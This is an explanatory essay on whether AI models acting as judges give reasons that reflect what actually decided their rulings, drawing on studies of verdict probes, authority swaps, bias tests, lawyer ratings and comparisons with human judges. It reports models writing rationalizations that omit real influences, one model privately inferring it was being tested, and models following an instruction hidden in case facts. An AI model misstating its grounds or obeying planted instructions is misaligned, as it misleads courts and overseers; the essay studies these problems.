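In a five-day course project posted on the forum LessWrong, JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz applied several of these methods to 92 criminal cases that Claude wrote. They mostly analyzed 18 ambiguous cases, in which neither verdict, guilty or innocent, came up more than seven times in ten runs.

Researchers inserted "VERDICT:" after each sentence of a small model's reasoning trace and measured whether the model leaned toward guilty or innocent. The lean went back and forth, and sometimes shifted in the final sentences. In one case, the police had found 47 grams of cocaine in the defendant's apartment, above a 28-gram threshold for presuming he meant to sell it. A sentence about the quantity and the drug paraphernalia moved the model sharply toward guilty. The next sentence, about the defendant's claim that he used the scale for dieting, moved it back to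 neutral. The best probe matched the direction of the lean at up to 95% of sentences in cases it hadn't trained on, but probes did much worse on other kinds of judgment.

In a separate test on a larger model, the researchers replaced one sentence of its reasoning at a time and let the model continue from there. Replacing some sentences often changed the verdict. Most of these sentences recalled facts, whereas earlier work on mathematics had found that planning sentences mattered most.

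JeaniceK and colleagues interpret the shifting lean as a sign of real deliberation, at least in some cases. That seems right for this model, though their choice of cases favored that interpretation. If the model rules guilty five times and innocent five times on the same file, the file alone doesn't determine the verdict, and the text the model writes before ruling probably does. The random choice of tokens therefore partly decides such a case.

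### Which kind of problem a ruling is

Barez and colleagues argue against treating a trace as an explanation without further checks. They require that the answer depend on every step and that the trace disclose every critical factor. They would also like the reasoning to meet the standards of its field, such as logic or law. They doubt that today's models can reliably meet these conditions, because a model computes along many paths at once and a trace is a single sequence of text. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly with a sort of lookup table for numbers of about that size, but when asked how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying digits.

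The best reply, which Barez and colleagues discuss, is that a model can't solve some problems without writing down intermediate results and reading them back, which makes the trace part of the computation. The graduate science questions fit this description, at least for R1. Barez and colleagues accept that researchers should judge faithfulness task by task, but they add that models sometimes do better when they can produce meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, before answering. So even where a long trace improves the answer, the improvement may not come from what the trace says.

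Some parts of a legal ruling clearly take several steps to work out, such as whether a claim is out of time after two suspensions of the deadline, what the damages add up to, or who owned a house over the years. If the ruling depends on one of these, the model probably needed the reasoning trace to reach it.

But a court often has only two or three rulings to choose from. A model can lean toward "affirmed" as soon as it has read the briefs, though it can hardly know the right total for damages before adding them up. Deciding whether a text message counts as written notice takes some recall and a judgment, and seems closer to the exam questions on which R1 had usually settled early. Many disputes over discretion and open-ended standards are similar, and these are also the disputes in which a hidden influence can most easily change the outcome. The results on criminal cases are evidence against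 this guess, but they come from a small model, and larger models seem to need less written reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

### When early commitment is rationalization

A model that settles on a ruling early may have done so for good reasons. An experienced housing judge who reads that a lease requires a signed letter may know the result at once and write an accurate opinion afterwards. Timing alone can't establish post-hoc rationalization, because it doesn't show why the model chose its ruling. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026), which measures when a model's preference among answers becomes stable, explicitly leaves open whether the stated reasons are faithful.

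To find the grounds, a tester can change the file and force a ruling before the first sentence of reasoning. Suppose two AI judges give these probabilities of ruling for the landlord at that point:

| File | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Lease requires a signed letter, famous firm | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Lease requires a signed letter, unknown firm | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Lease allows notice in any form, famous firm | 0.08 | 0.85 |
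| Lease allows notice in any form, unknown firm | 0.07 | 0.45 |

On the first file, both judges are almost certain before they start writing, and both might produce the same opinion about the missing letter. Judge A's early answer depends on the lease, so its opinion is accurate. Judge B's early answer depends mainly on the firm: changing the firm moves that answer by 0.35 or 0.40, while changing the lease moves it by 0.10 or 0.15. Its opinion is therefore largely a rationalization. A probe applied only to the first file would not distinguish the two judges.

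A careful reader of the opinion could catch some rationalization without such tests. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes a model whose reasoning was often sound and took account of the premises, but whose answer did not follow from it.

Settling on a ruling late doesn't show that an AI judge's reasons are unbiased either. Each sentence about the lease may change the probability of a given ruling, as the sentences about cocaine did, while the firm's name affects which facts the model recalls and in what order. The written reasoning would then help determine the ruling but still be biased by the firm's name.

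### Putting internal activity into words

The probes in these studies detect only what researchers trained them to find, such as a lean toward guilty. Newer tools describe a model's internal activity in ordinary language, so they might reveal an influence that no tester had thought of. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool, built by Anthropic researchers. One copy of a model turns a snapshot of internal activity into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the snapshot from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction.

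The descriptions have revealed traits such as a user's gender or occupation, which the model had inferred from context. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, they also indicated that the model sometimes inferred it was being tested without saying so. But the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful, so the researchers checked their findings by other methods. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) presents a related technique, developed at Anthropic, for identifying concepts that a model is ready to put into words, including reasoning steps that never appear in its output.

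Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that should be useful within about 18 months. Tools that turn internal activity into text now underlie monitors for the company's deployed models, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that interpretability tools gave no advantage over reading the transcript alone, even with a model that reasoned before answering.

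If such a tool produced the words "prestigious law firm" just before the AI judge ruled on the boiler, an auditor would learn that the model had registered the firm, but not whether the firm had changed the ruling. To find that out, the auditor would still have to rerun the file with the other firm's name in it. These tools also need access to the model's internal activity, so a court that rents a commercial model would usually have to ask the vendor to run them.

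## Tests of stated reasons in legal decisions

Rerunning the boiler file with another law firm's name tests for an influence the opinion leaves out. A tester can also check the reason the opinion gives. If the AI judge says the tenant lost because of the lease's notice clause, the tester can ask it to decide the same facts under an unrelated clause, such as the subletting clause. If the tenant loses again and the opinion now cites the subletting clause, both clauses may have had little effect on the result.

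In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) ran tests of this kind on seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They used human rights cases, US court opinions and commercial contracts.

### Swapping the authority

Sadhu and colleagues use "authority" loosely to mean any provision, precedent or legal category that a question asks about. In the basic version of their test, they gave a model the facts of a case and asked whether a particular authority had been violated or applied. The prompt told the model to reason step by step, name the authority it relied on, and end with a verdict. They then repeated the question with the same facts but an unrelated authority. They recorded how often the model named the authority it was asked about and how often its verdict changed.

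One test keeps the facts of a case the same and changes which law the model is asked about. In an invented example, prison staff read a detainee's private medical letters without his consent. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private and family life, so a model asked about Article 8 would typically find a violation. Article 3 forbids torture and inhuman treatment, which these facts don't obviously involve, so the same model should find no violation when asked about Article 3. If it found a violation both times, it would probably still have given plausible reasons under each article, but the facts alone would seem to have determined the verdict.

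The models named the right authority in 66.7 to 100% of their answers, but their verdicts changed much less reliably. The ranges below cover all the models Sadhu and colleagues tested on each kind of material, usually with 30 cases per model.

| Material | What the researchers changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights cases | Convention article | 31.0–65.5% |
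| US Supreme Court opinions | Area of law, such as criminal procedure | 30.0–76.7% |
| Nondisclosure agreements | Contractual obligation | 43.3–50.0% |
| Excerpts from US decisions (CaseHOLD) | Name of the cited precedent | 0.0–21.7% |

The CaseHOLD figures are the lowest, but they are weak evidence of unfaithfulness. In that task, a model reads an excerpt from a court decision and chooses which of five holdings belongs in a gap. Sadhu and colleagues replaced the name of the cited precedent with "Doe v. Roe" and changed nothing else. A good lawyer would often pick the same holding without the name, because the rest of the excerpt shows what the precedent was about. The Supreme Court task also differs considerably from ordinary legal reasoning, since the model only has to determine whether an opinion belongs to a given area of law.

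The researchers also tracked how each verdict formed by reading the model's leaning from its internal activity at the end of every sentence. They counted a verdict as settled from the first sentence after which the leaning stayed the same. No verdict settled before the model first named the authority. But the models nearly always named the authority in their opening sentence, as the prompt encouraged them to, and the readings began only when that sentence ended, so they would have missed a verdict that formed earlier.

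A more useful test was whether a model named the authority again after its verdict had settled. On the Article 8 cases, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B did so 70% of the time and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B only 33%. Yet swapping the article changed 31% of Qwen's verdicts and 59% of Llama's. Thirty cases are too few to rank the two models with confidence, but a reader shouldn't assume that a verdict depends on Article 8 just because the opinion mentions it repeatedly.

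### What an unchanged verdict means

A model can change its verdict because it is unstable, and it can rightly keep the same verdict if both authorities lead to the same result. Sadhu and colleagues ran several comparisons to distinguish these possibilities. The table gives their results for five models on the European cases.

| Model | Named Article 8 | Changed verdict when question reworded | Changed for a placeholder authority | Changed for Article 3 | Changed for Article 3, correct answers differ |
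|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 13.8% | 43.3% | 33.3% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 13.8% | 51.7% | 31.0% | 51.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 23.3% | 46.4% | 58.6% | 53.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 80% | 14.8% | 17.9% | 40.7% | 21.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100% | 16.7% | 10.0% | 36.7% | 43.3% |

Rewording the question without changing its meaning altered 14 to 23% of verdicts. Swapping the article altered more verdicts on every model, so the models did respond to the article to some extent. But an AI judge that reverses one verdict in seven when the question is reworded has a serious problem, even if its written reasons accurately reflect what determined its rulings.

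The results for the placeholder, an authority with no legal standing, are harder to interpret. The researchers treat them as another measure of general instability, and by that measure both Qwen models reacted more to a meaningless authority than to a real one. However, nobody can violate a provision that doesn't exist, so a model that based its rulings on the named authority should have withdrawn every finding of violation. Half the cases in the sample were real violations of Article 8. On this reading, Gemma's 10% is the worrying figure, because Gemma apparently kept reaching the same verdicts with no law to support them.

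The raw percentages can mislead because they include changes that shouldn't have happened. In the nondisclosure agreements, the correct answers for the two obligations differ in 12 of the 30 agreements, so a model that made no mistakes would change its verdict in exactly 40% of cases. The models changed theirs in 43 to 50%, which is close to that rate but includes some incorrect changes. Qwen3-8B changed its verdict on 8 of the 12 agreements where it should have, and on 5 of the 18 where it shouldn't have.

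The best comparison therefore uses only cases where the correct answers differ, for example because the European Court found a violation of Article 8 or Article 3 but not both. A model that follows the authority and applies it correctly must change its verdict in all of these cases. The five models in the table did so in 21 to 53% of the European cases, 33 to 67% of the Supreme Court cases, and 50 to 67% of those on the agreements.

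Even here, a model may have made a mistake. Suppose a model bases each verdict entirely on the named article and is right 89% of the time, as Qwen3-8B was in the main test. If it is equally accurate on both articles and its mistakes are independent, its two verdicts will differ whenever it gets both right or both wrong, which is about 80% of the time (0.89² + 0.11²). Qwen3-8B's verdicts differed in only 48% of these European cases, so ordinary error probably isn't the whole explanation. On the contracts, where it was right 77% of the time, the same calculation predicts that its verdicts would differ about 65% of the time, and they differed in 67%. Ordinary error could therefore explain all the contract cases where the verdicts didn't differ. The contracts give little reason to doubt the stated reasons, though the European cases give more.

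### How far the audit reaches

The prompt required the models to name an authority, so the high naming rates partly reflect compliance with that instruction. They don't show how often a model would cite Article 8 unprompted, or whether an authority it chose for itself would matter more to its verdict. An AI judge deciding the boiler dispute would have to choose which authority to cite, and it might cite the notice clause because that clause had determined its ruling.

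Swapping the authority also changes the question, for example from "Did this violate Article 3?" to "Did this violate Article 8?", and a model could answer both from a general sense of how often such claims succeed. Sadhu and colleagues concede that their comparisons reduce this problem without removing it. A tester using a lease can avoid the problem by rewriting the notice clause to allow notice in any form, which changes the governing rule but not the question of whether the tenant gave valid notice.

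None of the models was close to the frontier. The largest, Llama-3.3-70B, is about two years old. It had the highest rate of changed verdicts on the Supreme Court task, at 76.7%, but a typical 40% on the European cases. Legal-Δ-14B, which other researchers trained for legal reasoning, had rates of 70% and 33%, although Sadhu and colleagues had to reconstruct it from published parts. Some of the smaller models were also inaccurate. Llama-3-8B got 48% of its answers right on the European task, where guessing would have got half. Stronger models might follow the law more closely, or they might be better at writing about a provision that doesn't affect their verdicts, and this experiment doesn't show which.

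In a separate test, the models mostly returned whatever verdict an instruction hidden in the case facts told them to return.

Sadhu and colleagues also describe a related experiment, Jambula's *FACET* (2026), which altered the facts of US tort cases (civil claims over wrongs such as negligence) instead of the authorities. Jambula then checked whether a model updated its account of which factors mattered. The model did so for moderately canonical factors but not for highly canonical ones, presumably those that every textbook treats as central. If that result holds up, an AI judge in a negligence case might say that the harm was foreseeable, and that this was important, whether or not the facts still supported it. Readers would also be least likely to question these familiar factors.

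### Traits that should make no difference

Swapping authorities tests influences that are mentioned in an opinion. Other researchers have looked for influences that an opinion should have no need to mention, such as the defendant's sex or wealth, and have found many.

In the largest of these studies, *LLMs on Trial* (2025), Hu, Xue and colleagues started with 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and produced 177,100 versions of the facts by changing one trait at a time. Their 65 traits included the defendant's sex and wealth, the judge's age, and whether the court broadcast the trial online. They left out crimes for which a trait could be legally relevant, as the defendant's occupation could be in a bribery case. Sixteen models then acted as the judge and set a sentence.

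With randomness at its lowest setting, changing a trait changed the sentence in more than 15% of documents on average. Many of those changes could be noise, so Hu and colleagues also tested whether each of 96 trait values moved sentences consistently in one direction. Each test had a one-in-ten chance of a false positive, so a completely fair model would appear biased on about ten of the values. Fourteen of the 15 models in this part of the study appeared biased on far more than chance would explain. Where sex or household registration had an effect, women generally received shorter sentences and defendants registered in rural areas received longer ones. Researchers have found both patterns among human judges and jurors.

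Two of the strongest influences were the level of the court and the restrictions placed on the defendant before trial, though it is debatable whether either is irrelevant. Higher courts generally hear more serious cases, so a model might reasonably infer from the court's name that the crime was worse than the summary suggested. The influence of the defendant's wealth, which affected 10 of 13 models, is harder to justify.

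The study can't show whether the models' stated reasons would have mentioned these biases, because the prompt told them to give direct answers "without any extra explanations" and to return only the predicted sentence in a fixed format. The predictions were also off by more than five years on average, and most of the models were small or medium-sized. But the more accurate models tended to be more biased. Hu and colleagues suggest that models become more accurate by learning the patterns in past judgments, including the unfair ones.

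*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) tested prestige, which is closer to the famous law firm example. Five commercial models read short invented cases that were identical except for one detail, and Liu averaged ten answers to each version. In an employment discrimination case, all five awarded 1.6 to 3.1 times as much against a prestigious company as against an ordinary one. The ratio for human juries is about three. In an embezzlement case, DeepSeek V3.1 sentenced a doctor to 3.1 years and a receptionist to 2.1 years for the same thefts. The three other models that answered gave the two defendants sentences within about three months of each other, and they didn't all give the longer sentence to the same defendant. Changing an expert witness from Ohio State to Yale affected the models much less than it affected people.

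In both of the larger effects, prestige counted against the party who had it, so a tester who expected famous names to win might miss them. Some of the difference in damages could also be legitimate, if a model assumed that employees of a prestigious company earned more and so lost more pay. Ten answers are also a small sample when they vary so much. Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million.

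Liu also tested the virtuous victim effect, the tendency to think better of people's character because someone has harmed them. The models rated a student's morality and trustworthiness 0.5 to 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale if a classmate had broken her iPad, compared with 0.5 points in an experiment with people. An AI judge's assessment of a victim's credibility might therefore partly reflect the harm the victim suffered. Liu analyzed only the models' numerical answers, and nobody has checked whether their written answers mentioned the company's reputation, the doctor's status or the broken iPad.

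### Jurors who explained themselves

*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) introduces JuryBench, a set of 500 invented and deliberately controversial US criminal cases. Each case has two versions of the defendant, one who fits a social stereotype and one who contradicts it. Twenty models played jurors with different backgrounds and political views, and produced 432,000 verdicts, each with a written justification of about 50 words.

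Wu measured the fit between a defendant and a juror by multiplying two scores, each on a scale from −5 (most conservative) to +5 (most liberal). The first was the juror's politics, and the second was an estimate of whether the defendant's background would appeal more to conservatives or liberals. A defendant at +3 has a fit of 12 with a liberal juror at +4 and −12 with a conservative juror at −4. Wu then compared verdicts with and without a statement from the defendant. For most models, the statement helped the defendant more when the fit was better, and no model showed a significant effect in the other direction. Fit predicted the change in verdicts more consistently than how moving or remorseful the statement was.

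Some of the justifications disclosed this influence. One simulated juror wrote, "As a mother I feel deep compassion," and another trusted the defendant "as a father and small-business owner." In others, the influence was harder to detect. One juror whose politics were opposed to the defendant's background gave a harsher verdict after hearing him, and complained that he had dwelt on his "privileged status" instead of showing remorse. That complaint could reflect an honest assessment of the speech or dislike of the man.

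Wu quotes these as examples but doesn't count how many justifications mention the juror's sympathies, or compare that number with how often those sympathies changed the verdict. So JuryBench shows that models can disclose such influences, but not that they usually do. Disclosure would probably also be harder in court than in JuryBench. The prompt gave each juror a personality and said that the juror's background "may affect your decision", so a model could admit partiality without contradicting its instructions. An AI judge couldn't, because its operator would tell it to be impartial.

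The method also had the model check after each verdict whether the verdict was consistent with its justification, and try again if it wasn't. This makes sense for simulating a jury, but it discards the inconsistent cases, which are some of the most revealing. If a court applied the same filter to an AI judge, the published reasons would fit the rulings more consistently but wouldn't reflect what determined them any more faithfully.

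The missing experiment wouldn't be especially difficult to run. A tester could take the Chinese case files, change the defendant's wealth, ask the AI judge for a full opinion with every sentence it imposes instead of forbidding opinions, and calculate a disclosure rate as in the planted-cue studies.

### What lawyers' ratings measure

Developers of legal AI more often evaluate explanations by asking lawyers to rate them. *Vichara* (Nair and Anish, 2026), a typical recent example, presents a system that predicts the outcomes of Indian appeals and explains its predictions. The system extracts the parties' positions and the court's findings on individual issues from the case document, summarizes the court's ruling, and predicts whether the appeal succeeded. After the prediction, a language model writes the explanation under headings such as "Applicable Law and Precedents" and "Analysis / Reasoning".

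The system generates the explanation last, with the predicted outcome as one of the inputs, so the explanation can't have influenced the prediction. The prompt asks for reasoning that justifies that outcome. The prediction and the explanation draw on much of the same material, but Nair and Anish didn't test whether the stated reasons were the ones that produced the prediction.

Three practicing advocates rated 25 explanations from each of four models, from 1 to 5, for clarity, usefulness and what the study calls linking. GPT-4o mini did best, averaging 4.57 for clarity, 4.37 for usefulness and 4.96 for linking. The instructions reserve a 5 for linking for a "strong and coherent justification that clearly supports the predicted decision." An advocate can judge that by reading the explanation beside the case, and a good argument written for a randomly chosen decision could also meet that standard.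 The linking score therefore doesn't measure whether an explanation reflects what determined the model's decision.

An explanation's score for linking appears to have little to do with whether its prediction was right. Three advocates each rated 25 explanations, and their average of 4.96 means the 75 ratings together fell only three points short of perfect. But the system predicted the wrong outcome in nearly one appeal in five. If the sample was typical, about five of the 25 explanations supported a wrong prediction, and at least two of those five must have received full marks from all three advocates. Volokh's persuasion test has the same weakness, as the boiler dispute showed.

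Nair and Anish also scored the explanations automatically, mostly by measuring how much their wording overlapped with explanations written by experts. Qwen2.5-7B came first on most of these measures, although the advocates had ranked it last or nearly last on all three of theirs. The automatic scores wouldn't help even if they agreed with the advocates, because resembling an expert's explanation is no evidence that the model ruled for the expert's reasons.

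The word "faithfulness" adds to the confusion because it has more than one meaning. *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, by Zhang, Gray and colleagues, describes an automated way to score legal arguments written by language models, and uses the word to mean that an argument contains nothing invented. An opinion in the boiler dispute could pass that test with accurate facts and citations and still omit the law firm. A court buying a system advertised as faithful should ask the vendor which meaning it intends.

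### Explanations that lawyers rejected

Conversely, lawyers sometimes find an explanation useless even though it does well on tests of faithfulness. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, trained a small model to predict from the text of a case whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. They used two methods to pick out the fragments of text that the prediction depended on.

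The fragments received a sufficiency score for how well they supported the prediction on their own, and a comprehensiveness score for how much the prediction weakened without them. Suppose the model gives a violation a probability of 0.9 on the full text, 0.8 on the fragments alone, 0.7 on the text without the fragments, and 0.5 on a blank page. Replacing the full text with a blank page lowers the probability by 0.4. Keeping only the fragments lowers it by 0.1, so they preserve three quarters of the text's contribution and the sufficiency score is 0.75. Deleting the fragments lowers it by 0.2, which is half of 0.4, so the comprehensiveness score is 0.5.

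The better of the two methods on these measures, MaRC, scored 0.61 for sufficiency and 0.78 for comprehensiveness, against 0.25 and 0.45 for randomly chosen fragments. A legal expert then read only the fragments from ten cases and judged whether they supported a finding of violation and whether they were sufficient for one. MaRC's fragments failed both tests in seven cases, and the other method's failed both in nine. Many were scraps such as "stated that, based" or parts of dates. A second expert marked up the same cases and chose whole passages that followed the events in order.

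Namazov and colleagues conclude that the model's grounds differ sharply from a lawyer's. They may be right, and a court would want to know this before relying on the model. But the methods may also have split sensible grounds into fragments too small to recognize, and the expert's main complaint was that the fragments were incomprehensible. The faithfulness scores are also open to dispute, since another standard test ranked the two methods in the opposite order. Ten cases and one expert are too few to settle the question, and the model only classified cases, so it wrote no reasons that could misstate how it reached its result.

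The researchers also tried replacing the expert with language models. The best agreement with the expert was 0.40, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, with an uncertainty range of 0.05 to 0.71. Even with closer agreement, the models would only have let the researchers measure plausibility in more cases.

Ratings could be better evidence of faithfulness if someone changed what the raters saw. In Vichara, the predicted outcome is an input to the final step, so a tester could reverse it, ask the system to explain the opposite result, and have different advocates rate each explanation. If the explanation of the real prediction scored 4.9 and the explanation of the reversed one scored 2, the case material would at least be limiting what the system could plausibly write. If both scored 4.9, the ratings would be no evidence of why the system had predicted one outcome instead of the other.

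## Whether human judges do any better

Nobody asks human judges to prove that their stated reasons were the ones that determined their rulings. Volokh thinks judges often react to a case first and explain their decision later, and he sees no reason to ask more of a machine. His argument depends on a factual claim about human judges, which researchers have tested by giving real judges invented cases. Researchers have since given two of those cases to language models.

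### Hunches and explanations

About a century ago, two legal realists argued that judges often reach a conclusion before they find the legal reasons for it. In *The Judgment Intuitive* (1929), Joseph Hutcheson, a federal judge in Texas, wrote that in hard cases he studied the materials, brooded, and waited for a hunch about the right result. He worked out the legal justification afterwards. Jerome Frank, a lawyer who later became a federal appeals judge, argued in *Law and the Modern Mind* (1930) that judges, like other people, usually start from a tentative conclusion and look for premises that support it.

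Most judges publicly reject this view. Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015), in *Heart Versus Head*, collect such denials, including Elena Kagan's remark at her Supreme Court confirmation hearing that "it's law all the way down." The researchers' own experiments, however, suggest that judges can't put aside their feelings about litigants.

Judges who deny being swayed may well be sincere. In a study described in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers strongly favored the pair on the far right. None mentioned its position, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain a choice by drawing on common beliefs about what makes such a choice sensible, not by observing their own thinking. A judge who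 explains a ruling by citing precedent may be doing the same.

### Two generals

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, tested this with 32 US federal judges and an appeal adapted from a real one at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A general had supplied an armed group in Bosnia with ammunition, fuel and officers' pay, knowing that it was committing grave crimes against civilians. The trial court had sentenced him to 27 years for aiding and abetting those crimes. According to the study's *Online Appendix*, the only question on appeal was a legal one, whether aiding and abetting requires help "specifically directed" at a crime. Both sides agreed that the general's help was not specifically directed at the crimes, so a judge who thought the law required this had to acquit him, regardless of his character.

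Half the judges read about Ante Horvat, a Croat who deeply regretted the bloodshed and later helped lead a reconciliation commission. The other half read about Borislav Vuković, a Serb nationalist who had ridiculed the tribunal. Spamann and Klöhn also varied the precedent. Some judges received an earlier decision that expressly rejected the specific-direction requirement, and others received one that stated the requirement in passing. The judges had 50 minutes to read the briefs and other documents, rule, and write a short paragraph of reasons.

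In Spamann and Klöhn's study, judges affirmed one general's conviction 45 percentage points more often than the other's, and the precedent had no detectable effect. Law professors surveyed for the study had predicted that the precedent would matter more. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, but none mentioned the general's characteristics.

This is the law-firm test with human judges instead of an AI, and it also can't show which rulings the hidden factor changed. The two generals differed in nationality, remorse and later career, so any of these could have produced the gap. A paragraph written under time pressure is also a poor sample of what a judge would publish after weeks of work with clerks.

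Spamann et al. (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, extended the experiment to 299 judges in Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States. They added a much stronger precedent for acquittal, a disguised version of the tribunal's actual decision on the same facts. They also asked each judge to set a sentence after seeing an example sentence of 10, 25 or 40 years. Precedent had a barely detectable effect, which they estimated to be smaller than the effects of the general's character and the arbitrary example. The data include the American results from 2016 (Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues, 2020, *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*), so the larger study is only partly a new test.

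The Chinese judges instead left out precedent. They may not cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, and in surveys most had said that precedent played at most a marginal role. Yet *Precedents and Chinese Judges* (Liu, Klöhn and Spamann, 2021) found that precedent seemed to influence their rulings significantly, and that they spent more time reading earlier cases than statutes. An opinion can evidently be unfaithful by leaving out a respectable legal reason as well as an embarrassing one. But this result comes from one country out of seven, and the more groups researchers look at, the more likely one is to stand out by chance.

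### Whether writing reasons restrains a judge

A judge who reaches a biased result must still give written reasons for it. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, gave serving Chinese judges cases containing facts that should not have affected the outcome but did. The judges could use a range of legal techniques to justify the biased decisions. In the boiler dispute, for example, a judge who dislikes the tenant could read "written notice" narrowly without saying anything a lawyer would find odd.

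But having to give reasons can also change the decision. *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu, 2018) reports experiments in which Chinese judges received material meant to make them dislike a defendant. Those who had to write their reasons before deciding were significantly less affected than those who decided straight away. A forced period of deliberation had a similar effect, so the benefit may come from slowing down rather than from writing reasons.

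*Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* (Katz and Zamir, 2025) reports four experiments on cases where the legal rule and the fair result conflict. According to *Judicial Decision Making*, a Bar-Ilan University page on Katz's research, judges who gave written justifications tended to follow formal legal rules more closely and rely less on their sense of fairness. An opinion that cites a rule is therefore more likely to be faithful, because having to write it pushes the judge toward the rule.

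In Liu's last experiment, judges' biases grew stronger when they delegated the writing of reasons, much as they might to a law clerk. If delegating to an AI has the same effect, a judge who decides first and then has an AI write the opinion would lose whatever discipline the writing provides, and the opinion would probably read better than one she wrote herself.

### GPT-4o hears the appeal

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave the two generals' appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o. They ran each of the four versions 25 times, for 100 rulings in all, each with a paragraph of reasons. The model could not take in the longest documents whole, so they supplied summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent. They compared its rulings with a corrected set of data on 31 judges. (Three judges had voted to acquit although their own reasons pointed toward affirming the conviction, and Spamann and Klöhn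 had since corrected for this.) The following rates can be worked out from the results they report:

| Share of rulings that affirmed the conviction | Judges | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Remorseful general, precedent favors conviction | 40% | 100% |
| Remorseful general, precedent favors acquittal | 83% | 80% |
| Hostile general, precedent favors conviction | 100% | 96% |
| Hostile general, precedent favors acquittal | 88% | 72% |

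Overall, GPT-4o affirmed the conviction 98% of the time when the precedent favored conviction and 76% when it favored acquittal. It affirmed 90% of the remorseful general's convictions and 84% of the hostile general's, a difference that could easily be chance. The human judges affirmed 56% of the remorseful general's convictions and 93% of the hostile general's. If anything, they affirmed less often when the precedent favored conviction.

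GPT-4o cited precedent in 99% of its explanations, and the judges did so in 61% of theirs. Neither ever gave the general's character as a reason. Precedent affected GPT-4o's rulings and the general's character had no detectable effect on them, so on these two factors its explanations matched its behavior better than the judges' explanations matched theirs. The general's character did affect the judges' rulings, but nobody could have learned this by comparing the two sets of explanations.

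The evidence for this contrast is limited. Almost all of the judges' gap comes from the table's first row, which represents about ten people. With the other precedent, the two generals did about equally well. GPT-4o affirmed in most runs when the precedent favored acquittal, so although it regularly cited the precedent, the precedent didn't necessarily decide each case. With only 50 runs for each general, a true difference of ten points could have gone unnoticed.

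A small change in GPT-4o's instructions produced an influence that its explanations left out. When Posner and Saran asked it to evaluate the trial court's decision as a legal scholar instead of ruling as a judge, it agreed with the conviction more often for the remorseful general than for the hostile one, the reverse of what the human judges did. Its explanations never mentioned the general's character. Posner and Saran also ran eight tests on newer models that could read every document in full. Character affected the rulings in four of them, once in the opposite direction to the human judges. Posner and Saran suggest that the summaries given to GPT-4o had removed the subtle cues about character. That is hard to reconcile with their own description of the materials, in which those cues appear only in the agreed facts and the briefs, both of which GPT-4o received word for word. The results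 may instead reflect differences between the models.

### The damages cap

The model's result was cleaner in a more ordinary case. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, had asked 61 federal judges which state's law governed a car accident. A passenger had suffered $750,000 of pain, disfigurement and similar losses. Kansas law, as the materials presented it, capped such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law did not. Judges sitting in Wyoming had to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. Those in South Dakota had to apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which the experimenters took to mean the state where both parties lived at the time. The experimenters swapped the roles of Kansas and Nebraska and varied which party deserved more sympathy.

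In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) ran the eight versions on GPT-5, 25 times each. GPT-5 followed the law, as the experimenters defined it, in all 200 runs, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Sympathy had no detectable effect on either. In South Dakota, GPT-5's sample opinion relies on the parties' shared home state. The accident site and the shared home always changed together in this experiment, so the South Dakota results alone couldn't show which mattered. But with the same accident site and home state, GPT-5 made the opposite choice in Wyoming, as Wyoming's rule requires. This is good evidence that the doctrine it cited affected its ruling.

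The opinion may have played no part in this. The prompt asked for the decision before the rationale, so the published reasons came too late to affect the ruling, although GPT-5 does reason in a hidden trace before it answers. In the war crimes case, GPT-4o had ruled in much the same way when Posner and Saran asked for no rationale.

The judges seem to have disliked the cap on damages. Among the judges in South Dakota, 17 of 23 departed from the expected answer when it would have capped the damages, but only 9 of 25 did when it would not. None of the 17 mentioned the cap. Nine of them wrote that the parties had no common home, because they looked at where the parties lived at the time of the lawsuit instead of the accident. Of the 9 who departed in the other group, 5 made the same mistake, which in their case led to the cap. The mistake was therefore about twice as common when it avoided the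 cap. This could be chance, but it is also what one would expect if judges scrutinize an argument less when they like its conclusion.

Some judges were more open. Two in Wyoming expressly invoked a public policy exception to avoid the cap, and one in South Dakota remarked on the size of the awards as a "non-legal" thought. Of the 21 wrong rulings by GPT-4o, which Posner and Saran had tried before GPT-5, 7 mentioned the cap. On this point, the older model's rulings disclosed more than the judges' did.

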